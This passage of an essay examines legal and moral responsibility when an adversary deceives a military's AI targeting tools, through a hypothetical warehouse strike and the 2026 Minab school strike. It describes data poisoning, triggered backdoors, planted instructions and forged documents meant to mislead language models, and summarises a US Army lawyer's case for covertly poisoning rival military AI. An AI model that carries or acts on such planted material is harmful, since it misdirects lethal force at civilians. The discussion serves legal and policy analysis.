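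Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy against software. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), preferred the view that "adversary" in the treaty means a human, since a machine only executes its program. He later co-wrote *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), which argues that the rule should apply whenever a false signal of protection makes the other side hold its fire. Otherwise, the more carefully an army built its systems to respect hospitals, the more easily an enemy could exploit them without breaking the law. The dispute hardly affects an intelligence summary, because a human analyst reads it and is deceived too.

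The protocol binds only the states that have joined it, which include Russia, Ukraine and China but not the United States or Israel. Customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as law, binds all of them and contains similar rules on ruses, perfidy, human shields and precautions, though the details differ. According to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, the American military's law of war manual suggests that a false claim of protection may be lawful if the aim is to capture enemy soldiers. The protocol forbids that. The International Criminal Court's statute makes treacherous killing and wounding a war crime, but not treacherous capture, as the Case Matrix Network explains. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the court.

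### When a lie counts as an attack

The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Neither a web post nor computer code is violent in itself, and lawyers have spent years working out when a cyber operation is an attack. Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) compares two answers. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide by international experts, defines a cyber operation as an attack if its author can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage objects. The American manual's test is whether the effects would count as a use of force if someone had caused them by physical means. Both tests depend on consequences, so under either one a lie that leads to a missile strike on a warehouse could be an attack.

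Whether the party that planted the material counts as an attacker matters because attackers have heavier duties. An attacker must verify the target, limit the danger to civilians and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. A party that isn't attacking must still take constant care to spare civilians and direct its operations only at military objectives, but it doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against military gain.

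If B deceives A and A fires, the question is which of them owes the attacker's duties. Kwik begins with the Oslo Manual of 2020, another guide by legal experts, which covers a hacker who interferes with an enemy weapon without fully controlling it. Under the manual, the hacker takes on the attacker's duties by knowingly directing the weapon at a chosen target, or by intending it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. A hacker who only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate does not take on those duties, but may still breach the lighter ones. Boothby had earlier called this milder kind of interference a "parry", meaning that it deflects an attack without choosing a new target.

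Kwik thinks this leaves a gap. The army that uses an AI system often cannot see that someone has manipulated it. If only that army has the duties of an attacker, the people who manipulated the system have no duty to weigh the danger, even though only they know about it. He therefore argues that whoever manipulated the system should take on those duties if the harm was foreseeable. The table applies his test to the three aims.

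| Aim | Does the deceiver want civilians to die? | Can it foresee deaths? | Can it control who is hit? | Does it owe an attacker's duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide its own forces | No | Seldom | No, but often there is no strike | Usually not |
| Degrade the enemy's system | No | Sometimes | Barely | Only if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Steer a strike onto civilians | Yes | Yes | Largely, if the enemy believes the lie | Yes |

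*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), also by Kwik, describes an invented case much like the warehouse. An army hands out toy turtles at a market in an occupied town. A pattern on the shells makes the occupier's automatic guns misidentify the toys as rifles, and the guns kill dozens of shoppers. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was itself an attack on civilians, carried out through the enemy's guns, and possibly a war crime. By the same reasoning, B's posts were an attack on civilians carried out through A's analysts.

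B's lawyers could still point to the words "against the adversary" and argue that, if the warehouse workers were B's own citizens, B used no violence against its adversary and so made no attack. The turtle case doesn't directly settle this, though the victims there may also have been the deceiver's own people. The argument relies on the treaty's wording, but it is unattractive because it would give a state more freedom to get its own civilians killed than the enemy's.

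Another objection is that Kwik's test covers too much, because almost any wartime lie might send fire to the wrong place. He cites British false reports in the Second World War that led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Presumably the British wanted to draw bombs away from the real targets, not to destroy homes. If they could foresee where the bombs would fall, his test would make them attackers of a kind. That sounds harsh, but it would only have required them to estimate how many people the new aim would kill and look for a less dangerous lie, as a decent officer should do anyway. If the reports moved bombs from a crowded district to an emptier one, they may have saved lives. B could not make that argument, because A was looking for soldiers and B sent the missile to grocers.

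Kwik accepts that intentions are hard to prove and suggests inferring them from the technique. For example, a backdoor that its maker can trigger at will is strong evidence that the maker wanted the result. With planted posts, an investigator would have to look at how B prepared. A film crew waiting near the warehouse before the missile arrived would be strong evidence of intent. B can delete its posts afterwards, so the best evidence may be the copies in A's document store.

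### Civilians as bait

*Rule 97. Human Shields*, a customary rule set out by the International Committee of the Red Cross, prohibits using human shields in every kind of armed conflict. The protocol also forbids using civilians' presence to protect military targets or to favour military operations. B's plan doesn't fit this ban neatly. A human shield works because the enemy knows that civilians are there and holds its fire, but B needed A not to know about the workers. Their presence didn't protect the brigade either, since an empty building that A mistook for a headquarters would have drawn the missile just as well. A prosecutor could argue that B used the workers to favour its operations, but this would stretch the usual meaning of a shield.

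B could also do the reverse and invent civilians, posting that forty families were sheltering above the brigade's basement so that A would call off a strike. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not shielding, because it puts no real civilian in danger, though he thinks others could reasonably disagree.

B's clearest breach may be of Article 58 of the protocol, which requires each side to do everything feasible to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. Customary law has a similar rule. B held the town, created the danger and could have removed it by choosing another building. B would be in breach even if a court decided that the posts were not an attack. But the rule covers only civilians under B's control. If the warehouse had been in a town that A held, B would have owed the workers constant care and little else, unless the posts were an attack.

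### How far ahead must B see?

Kwik thinks poisoned training data will less often count as an attack, because so much can happen between the poisoning and the harm. In his example, an adversary makes a weapon system fire more readily, but its owner will not use it for another month and will decide where to send it. The adversary cannot weigh the civilian harm of operations that nobody has planned yet. A backdoor is different because the adversary can choose when and where to trigger it.

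The delay between planting the material and the deaths matters less if the planted material identifies a victim. Pages that tie the wholesaler to the brigade may have no effect for a year, or ever, but B knows from the start who will be in the building if the pages work. Someone who buries a mine in a playground is not excused because it might not have gone off. Pages that only praise B's sham news site identify no victim. B becomes responsible for deaths later, when it uses the reputation they built to publish the story about the warehouse.

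Small risks also add up. If one poisoning operation has a 1% chance of causing a wrongful strike, its author might call the harm too remote to foresee. For a service that runs 100 such operations, the chance of at least one wrongful strike, assuming the risks are independent, is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

The officer in charge of any single operation can say that harm was unlikely, but the head of the service can't.

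Planted documents leave much less doubt about what B foresaw, because B writes them within days of the strike and names the building. If B's officer tested the documents on the public version of A's model and it named the warehouse in eight tests out of ten, the officer can hardly claim to be surprised when A's copy does the same.

How the human operator's decision affects B's responsibility remains uncertain. In Articles of War, Kwik points out that a manipulated language model does not directly cause the harm when it only advises an operator. He asks whether the operator was reasonable to follow the advice, and whether the adversary could foresee that the operator would. B could readily foresee this, because its officers wrote the posts to convince A's staff. The case for shifting duties to B is even stronger when the instruction is hidden, because A's analyst may have no chance to notice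 it.

Samuel White of the National University of Singapore argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that data poisoning happens mainly in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict does not yet apply, and that later deaths don't bring the earlier act under that law. He suggests relying on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision from 1899 under which principles of humanity still protect people in cases that no specific rule covers. He admits that many lawyers think the clause applies only in war, and that it provides no detailed rules. Morally, it makes no difference whether B wrote its pages a week before the war or a week after it began. Once the war has started, B also owes civilians constant care, which could include taking down poisoned pages that it still controls. This duty might close part of the legal gap, but taking down the pages would not help with models that have already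 learned from them.

### The case for American poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wants the United States to secretly poison its rivals' military AI. In his article for the Lieber Institute, he argues that China and Russia increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting, and that corrupting its training data would be cheap for the United States and expensive for them to detect. A rival's drones might then fail to recognise American vehicles, or its commanders might lose faith in their software and go back to slower human decisions. He thinks recruiting an engineer inside the rival's programme is the surest method but also the riskiest. He also suggests adding small distortions over time, or planting a backdoor.

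Conti's legal argument is mainly about American law. Title 50 of the US Code allows covert action, meaning secret operations to influence conditions abroad, if the president approves it and the government notifies Congress. He argues that poisoning fits this definition and that the Pentagon could support an operation led by another intelligence agency. He wants planners to follow the principles of the law of war even in peacetime, though he doesn't claim that it binds such operations then. He says they should poison only military systems and design any trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations.

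A president's approval cannot make an operation lawful under international law. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, give Conti some support on that question. They conclude that poisoning China's AI data would probably not be a use of force, but might be an unlawful intervention if the United States used it to coerce China in matters that China has a right to decide for itself. But Corn and Jensen were considering sabotage to slow down research, whereas Conti wants some of the faults to reach the battlefield, where they could kill people.

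Conti acknowledges that a misfire could cause physical destruction, that a rival might go on using a damaged system, and that the rival might blame the United States for civilian deaths. But he also lists misfires among the benefits, because they make the rival less effective. Under Kwik's test, this comes close to admitting in writing that harm is foreseeable. To limit the blame, Conti proposes careful targeting, ethical oversight, and information campaigns to shape world opinion in advance, though the campaigns would not help the people harmed.

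Poisoning only military systems doesn't solve this problem, because a targeting model decides which people and vehicles are civilian. Suppose a rival's model examines 900 civilian vehicles a day and mistakes 1% of them for military ones, and that poisoning raises the rate to 3%:

900 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 18

The rival would wrongly flag 18 more civilian vehicles every day. These figures are invented, but they show the problem with Conti's more careful wording, that poisoning may "statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification". The planners could predict that the model would get some vehicles wrong, even though nobody could predict which ones.

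A narrow trigger is a better safeguard. If the fault appears only when an American tank is in view, civilians elsewhere are much safer. But a narrow trigger would also give the United States more control over the result, and so strengthen the legal case that it is the attacker and has an attacker's duties. An attacker must cancel an attack when it becomes clear that the target is civilian, and the United States could not withdraw a fault from someone else's model. White warns that poisoned data can be impossible to remove fully and often spreads, because civilian and military systems share datasets. If the operation planted its poison on the open web, American companies might train on it too.

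The most defensible version of Conti's plan would only hide American forces. Kwik notes that a system which overlooks targets becomes less violent, and a rival that stopped trusting its software might check targets more carefully by hand. The choice of false label still matters, because if the planted data trained the model to label American tanks as civilian lorries, a rival that discovered the trick might start firing at lorries. Training the model to label the tanks as empty road would be safer for lorry drivers.

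## What do the deceived military and the model's makers answer for?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed at least 157 people. The reported cause is an out-of-date record, and no public account alleges that an adversary planted anything. The strike is still relevant to the warehouse case, because an attacking force has the same duty to check a target whether its information is old or forged. A force that skips an easy check is responsible for skipping it, and the deceiver's guilt does not reduce that responsibility. The companies behind the force's software are responsible for less, mainly for faults that only they could have found or disclosed.

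### The school in Minab

Airwars (2026), a group that counts civilian casualties, identified all 157 by name. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13. Iranian officials first gave higher figures, but in April a local prosecutor lowered the official count to 156. Teachers had just begun sending the children home because the war had started. Many bereaved parents said the strike came half an hour or less after the school's first message.

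The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been part of the same compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that satellite images from 2013 show a single site, but images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that US Central Command still took the target's coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

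The software officers use to develop targets displayed alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes, according to CNN's sources. Two of those sources, cited in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

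Accounts of AI's part in the mistake differ. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that lists overreliance on Maven among several causes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. The article's headline therefore goes further than the investigation. Officials had earlier told the *New York Times* that AI was unlikely to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people. These accounts can all be true, since people may have skipped checks partly because they trusted the software. Nothing public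 connects Claude's output to the strike on the school.

The Pentagon has apparently still not published its findings. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version in April. A US official told CNN that publication was delayed because failures going back years needed further investigation. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in mid-October that advisers to Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The public account of the cause therefore depends on anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame another office.

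### What a check would have found

If those officials are right, the error survived at least five chances to catch it.

| Who or what | What could have exposed the mistake | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Satellite images from 2016 onwards | The old record stayed in the database |
| An analyst in 2019 | New walls and separate entrances | The analyst noticed them, but the note went into an unconnected system |
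| Senior commanders | Alerts in the targeting software | They bypassed the alerts |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | A review of the site before the strike | Cuts had left one person out of ten, and nobody from the team reviewed the site |
| Maven | A comparison of the record with newer data | It raised no flag |

None of these checks required secret knowledge. A 2018 satellite image already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

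Time was short on the day, because American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But the record had been wrong for nearly ten years. If comparing an old record with a recent image took 20 minutes, six analysts working eight-hour days could have checked 1,000 targets in about a week:

(1,000 × 20) / (6 × 8 × 60) ≈ 6.9 days

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes, in its account of a *Los Angeles Times* report, that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could also flag oddities for a person to review. In the warehouse case, however, State B's officers had relabelled the building on a public map. State A could still use the map, but it should delay a strike on any building labelled "school" until someone has looked, and never strike a building solely because it is labelled "army headquarters". B could exploit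 this by labelling its real command post as a school, but A would lose only the time it took to check.

A forger also tries to anticipate A's checks, which nobody did in Minab, so the same checking effort will catch fewer forgeries than stale records. But B had not removed the wholesaler's delivery times, and A had a copy of them.

### The duty to verify

An attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that they are not. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) describes this as a customary rule that applied to the war in Iran. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I includes the same duty among its "precautions in attack". "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a crew under fire is required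 to do less than planners who have a week. Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, so an attacker deceived by a good enough forgery can be blameless.

Article 52 of the protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that the enemy is not using a normally civilian building, such as a house or a school, for military action. The protocol does not bind the United States, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

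The treaty's examples don't include warehouses, but they are only examples, and a grocery business is an ordinary civilian use. A's lawyer might argue instead that nobody was in doubt, because the model's summary named the warehouse and the satellite image seemed to confirm it. If that were a defence, an army could escape the presumption by buying software whose output never expressed doubt. The duty to verify prevents this, because a feasible check would have raised doubt. The analyst only needed to ask the model what the warehouse was for, and the software would have fetched the delivery times.

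American courts have a rough test for whether skipping a precaution was careless, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. People should take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < chance of harm × size of the harm

The law of war doesn't use this formula, but it gives a sense of scale. Suppose the extra question takes one minute and saves one civilian building in every 1,000 targets, with 19 people inside:

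1,000 minutes / 19 lives ≈ 53 minutes per life

No commander could seriously argue that an hour of an analyst's time is too much to spend on saving a life. The estimate of an hour depends on the invented rate of one in 1,000, but even at one in 10,000, saving a life would take about nine hours.

A careless strike breaches the duty but is not necessarily a war crime. The International Criminal Court's statute covers people who intentionally direct attacks at civilians, so A's commander, who honestly believed the warehouse was a headquarters, would probably not be guilty under it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which might cover a commander who saw an alert and ignored it. Even if no court could convict any individual, state A could still have broken the law.

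### When is ignorance a fault?

A's analyst did not know that the building was full of grocery workers, and ignorance usually excuses people. Holly Smith examined the exceptions in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one of her cases, a doctor blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He didn't know of the danger because he had not kept up with his medical journals. Smith calls an earlier failure like this a "benighting act", because it leaves the person in the dark when they later act. The analyst's benighting act was to enter the warehouse in the database after looking only at a satellite image that could equally have shown a grocery business.

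Smith also asks whether the doctor is to blame for the blindness or only for not reading the journal. A second analyst might skip the same check on a building that turns out to be a real headquarters. The two analysts would be equally careless, and only luck would determine which of them contributed to nineteen deaths. It seems unfair to think much worse of the unlucky one. But the unlucky analyst's army owes the nineteen families an explanation and compensation, however much or little blame the analyst deserves.

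Gideon Rosen argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that far fewer people are to blame than it seems. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance came from an earlier failure for which they were also to blame. If they didn't realise at that time that they were failing, the same question arises about the earlier failure. So they are to blame only if, at some point, they knew what they ought to do and did something else. Outsiders can seldom tell whether this happened, so Rosen thinks they should seldom be confident in blaming anyone.

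Rosen's argument might well excuse A's analyst. Perhaps the training course described the model as reliable and never mentioned planted posts. But other people designed that course, approved the model for this work and set the quota of targets. If one of them read a warning about planted text and went ahead to meet a deadline, that person is to blame on Rosen's argument. The argument usually reduces blame, but in a large organisation it can also shift blame to more senior people.

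The reported facts of Minab come close to meeting even Rosen's standard. Commanders who bypass an alert know that they are skipping a step. They might still have believed that the war's urgency justified it, and Rosen would then ask where that belief came from. Cohen's sources used the word "expediency", which suggests that the commanders knew the proper procedure.

Many philosophers find Rosen's standard too lenient. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that others could reasonably expect them to avoid, if it came from faults such as laziness or overconfidence. Professions apply a standard closer to FitzPatrick's. Forgetting doesn't excuse a pilot who fails to check the fuel, because remembering is part of the job. An intelligence analyst's job likewise includes wondering who wrote a document. But the standard should still depend on what the analyst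 could see. If A's software showed only the summary, with no list of sources, most of the fault lies with whoever designed or bought it.

A's commander saw even less than the analyst. The file, which a lawyer had cleared, contained coordinates, an image and the label "probable command post". A commander can't repeat every subordinate's work, but the word "probable" was an obvious reason to ask what the estimate relied on, and the answer would have been a handful of web pages.

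### Pace, cuts and known weaknesses

An armed force decides how many targets its staff must process and how many people will check them. The Bloomberg investigation describes how the Pentagon made both decisions before Minab. Under Hegseth's orders, it cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Maven reduced the time needed for work such as building and vetting lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. A force that has fewer people check more targets can expect more mistakes, even if every checker is conscientious.

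Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the usual question, whether an AI system misidentified the school, is too narrow. On this view, AI systems amplify existing failures and make them routine by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement, even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence. The argument fits reports that staff expected Maven to detect stale data, whereas before they had such software they would have known that nobody else would check for it.

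It also fits the warehouse case. A's analyst might have read the forged posts one by one and noticed that the accounts were new, but A's managers made that unlikely by giving the analyst a summary and a quota.

The institution also answers for weaknesses it already knew about. After Emil Michael's March memo on how easily AI models can be manipulated, the Pentagon could hardly claim to be surprised by a planted falsehood. It also had older evidence that its tools needed supervision. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are out of date and concern image recognition, so they are little guide to the language models Maven uses now, but they show that the Pentagon had measured the software's faults before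 it relied on Maven in Iran.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab in a longer series of targeting mistakes. In 2015, an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and the United States called it a "tragic incident". In 2021, a strike on misidentified people there killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the United States called it a "tragic mistake". Both mistakes happened without a language model. A force with this history has had ample notice that misidentification kills people, and its duty to look for the causes grows with each case.

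The Pentagon must therefore also answer for what it did after Minab. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, normally review all the relevant intelligence after a noteworthy strike. By early July, nobody had ordered that review. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it, because the case needed someone independent. But Central Command restricted the investigators' findings from interviews to a handful of officers, according to Cohen's sources, while other commanders were still launching strikes. Withholding those findings was a new benighting act, to use Smith's term. If another commander repeated the mistake without having seen them, the people who withheld them would share the blame.

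### What buyers and sellers leave undone

A contract can fail to make anyone responsible for checking intelligence. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to catch bad intelligence, but Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are accurate, each side thought the other was responsible. The military had a duty to take precautions and could not transfer it to a supplier. Palantir could still be at fault if it knew about the misunderstanding and said nothing, or if its marketing encouraged it.

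After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, partly because firms would otherwise be afraid to make them. They do allow such evidence to show that a precaution was possible when someone disputes it. The update suggests that such a check was technically possible before February, but it doesn't show that Palantir had promised one.

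TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how civilian protection had become a selling point for Palantir by November. That will make it harder for the company to say next time that spotting bad intelligence is somebody else's job.

A's buyers could have avoided the problem by stating in the contract who must detect what. For example, the contract could have required the contractor to show the date and author of every document behind a summary, and A's staff to open those documents before proposing a target. The contractor would then answer for any date the software hid, while A would answer if the date was visible and nobody checked it.

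### What the model's developer could have done

In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief claimed that companies must safeguard their models. That is fair only for some weaknesses, because whoever can fix a problem should be responsible for it.

| Weakness | Who can do most about it | What they might answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | The developer | Poor screening, or silence about a suspected backdoor |
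| Planted instructions | The developer, and the contractor that builds the application | Weak training against stray commands, or letting the model act on them |
| Planted falsehoods in a document store | The armed force and its contractor | No record of origins, or nobody checking them |
| Out-of-date records | The armed force | Ignoring the date |

If B had poisoned the model's training data, the developer would have been the only party on A's side with a real chance of catching the manipulation. It would still be at fault only if it had neglected reasonable precautions. Current scanners are imperfect, and a company that used good ones and reported the results honestly would have met its responsibility.

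The developer can do little about forged eyewitness reports in A's own document store, but it can disclose how often such planted falsehoods lead its model to wrong answers. If it advertised only the model's resistance to hidden commands, a military customer would think the model more reliable than it is. Disclosure need not help adversaries much, since anyone with an account can run similar tests.

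A company that signs a contract with a defence ministry and lists intelligence analysis among its model's uses, as Dario Amodei did for Claude, can foresee that enemies will try to fool the model and that the model's output may reach a target file. Such a company might reply that it sells a general-purpose tool and can't foresee every use, but this is a weak defence. It is a good one only when the company had no such role, for example when a militia uses its public chatbot.

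Contract limits cover only the uses they mention, and neither of Anthropic's two would have prevented the warehouse strike. A developer has the most influence before it signs, because it has little power to stop a use once it has begun. Hours before the strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but Olson reports that it was so embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. A developer's objection could not have removed it any sooner.

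A person is complicit in a wrong when they contribute to it and know, or at least have good reason to know, what they are contributing to. The developer in the warehouse case was not complicit in B's crime, because it had no idea what B was planning. It could still be complicit in A's carelessness if its engineers learned that A was approving strikes based on summaries whose sources nobody had opened, and the company renewed the contract without protest. It could then no longer defend itself by saying that it had only sold software.

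Secrecy makes such knowledge unlikely. But Anthropic's inability to see how the military used its tools is not a complete excuse, because a company chooses the terms on which it sells. Agreeing to know nothing seems a little like leaving the medical journal unread. A developer could ask for regular error counts without target details, or for an outside auditor with a security clearance. If the customer refused, the developer would at least have learned something about the customer.

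The Pentagon insists that suppliers must have no say over lawful uses of their models, and it also wants them to keep those models safe. The two demands are compatible, since an aircraft manufacturer must build a safe aircraft even though it can't veto where an air force flies it. However, aircraft manufacturers usually learn why their aircraft crashed. If the Pentagon withholds the equivalent information about failed targeting, it can't reasonably expect suppliers to correct faults that appear only in use.

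### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that manufacturers and operators are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict, and therefore control, what it does. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that no person wrote and that may change in use. If nobody can predict its behaviour, nobody has enough control to be responsible for it in the usual way.

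Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asks who is to blame if an autonomous weapon deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not foresee the choice, and may have warned the buyer that the weapon was unpredictable. The commanding officer sent the weapon out but did not determine what it would attack. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Since a just war requires that someone be responsible for such deaths, Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

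In the warehouse case, unlike Sparrow's, the model wrote a sentence and people chose to act on it. Matthias's argument doesn't excuse them. Nobody at A could predict that the model would name a grocery warehouse, but responsibility doesn't require predicting the particular error. A haulage firm that sends out lorries with unreliable brakes is responsible for a crash even if it couldn't have predicted which lorry would fail or when. A knew that models repeat forgeries, so it had a responsibility to check what the model wrote.

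Deliberate manipulation changes the argument in two opposite ways. First, it partly closes the gap in responsibility, because somebody intended the harm that the model helped to cause. If the model had simply made up the warehouse's military role, and the error had survived every reasonable check, the deaths would have been an accident with no culprit.

In practice, though, manipulation can make it harder to hold anyone to account. Investigators may never identify B's officers, and even if they do, courts may be unable to try them. Somebody still committed the crime, but that may matter little to the families of the dead if the deceiver is never identified. A poisoned model adds to the difficulty, because investigators may be unable to tell a planted error from an ordinary one.

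People who were never deceived can also use the possibility of forgery as an excuse. According to ProPublica, the open-source investigators at Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school in Minab. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, but Trump suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". An army that had made an ordinary mistake could likewise blame it on undetected data poisoning. Nobody should accept that explanation until the army produces the planted document, or at least a test showing that the model behaves strangely.

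### Many hands

Minab shows that accountability can fail even without unexplained machine behaviour or an outside culprit. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, and each can blame somebody else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980.

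That excuse is weak. Suppose five people each check a target, and each check has an even chance of catching a bad one, independently of the others. A bad target gets through about 3% of the time if all five do their checks (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), and every time if all five skip them. Each person who skipped a check can truthfully say that four colleagues failed too, but any one of them could have halved the risk by doing the check, whatever the others did. Colleagues' failures are also a poor excuse for skipping a check meant to catch those failures.

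Kate Devitt's *Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (2022) examines how responsible people are for civilian harm when they work with AI in military teams. Some soldiers are bad and commit crimes, and some are too unwell to be responsible for what they do. Devitt is more concerned with good soldiers whom a military has "cooked" by putting them in a position where nobody could decide well. They may become detached from what they are doing, or suffer lasting guilt over deaths they had little power to prevent. They may also become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

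A's analyst is an obvious person to blame because their name is on the database entry, and investigators who wanted a quick result could stop there. Devitt proposes treating the risk as a matter of workplace safety. Before using a system, the military would check whether the person making each decision has the time, information and authority to be responsible for it. For the warehouse entry, the analyst might have four minutes, a paragraph and a satellite image, and no authority to delay the list. In that case, most of the blame belongs to whoever set those conditions.

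Time pressure shouldn't excuse everyone. An analyst who was too rushed to check an entry could still have written "unconfirmed, web sources only" beside it, which takes seconds and would have warned the commander. Somebody higher in the organisation did have time, since the commanders who decide how many targets to strike on the first day of a war usually choose that day themselves.

### Does the deceiver's guilt reduce everyone else's?

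After the strike, A's government would probably say that B had murdered the workers, and it would be right. It might then imply that little blame was left for A, as if blame were a fixed sum and more for one party meant less for the others.

A person doesn't become less to blame because others are also to blame. If two gunmen commit a murder together, each is fully guilty of it. A police officer who ignored a call for help is also to blame, but that doesn't make either gunman less guilty. How much blame people deserve depends on what they did, what they knew and what they could have done instead.

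A can better defend itself by pointing to B's skill. A more convincing forgery is harder to detect, so A may be less to blame for missing it. B's guilt, however, does not reduce A's blame. If the same posts had come from residents who mistook the wholesaler's vans for staff cars, A's analyst would have read the same words and skipped the same question about the building's use. A would have been just as careless, although nobody had lied.

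A is also a victim, as its defenders might point out. B used A's officers to kill people they had no wish to kill, and some of those officers may never recover. A has every right to be angry with B, but a person can suffer one wrong and commit another in the same event. A bank clerk who hands a customer's savings to a fraudster without the required identity check has been tricked and has also failed the customer.

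Having been deceived is an even weaker excuse in war. A shop assistant can usually assume that customers are honest, but an intelligence officer works against people whose job is to deceive. Ruses are lawful and common, so an army must expect them. A therefore has reason to take more care, and may be more to blame for believing an anonymous post in wartime than in peacetime.

Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed amount to be divided. If the nineteen families are owed 19 million dollars, every dollar B pays reduces what A owes. Many legal systems let victims claim the whole amount from any one of the parties at fault, who can then recover a share from the others. Crootof has proposed a related idea, "war torts", under which states would pay for certain wartime harm to civilians without anyone having to prove a war crime. Under either approach, A could pay the families in full and pursue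 B for its share after the war, so the families would not have to wait for two enemies to agree on who was more at fault.
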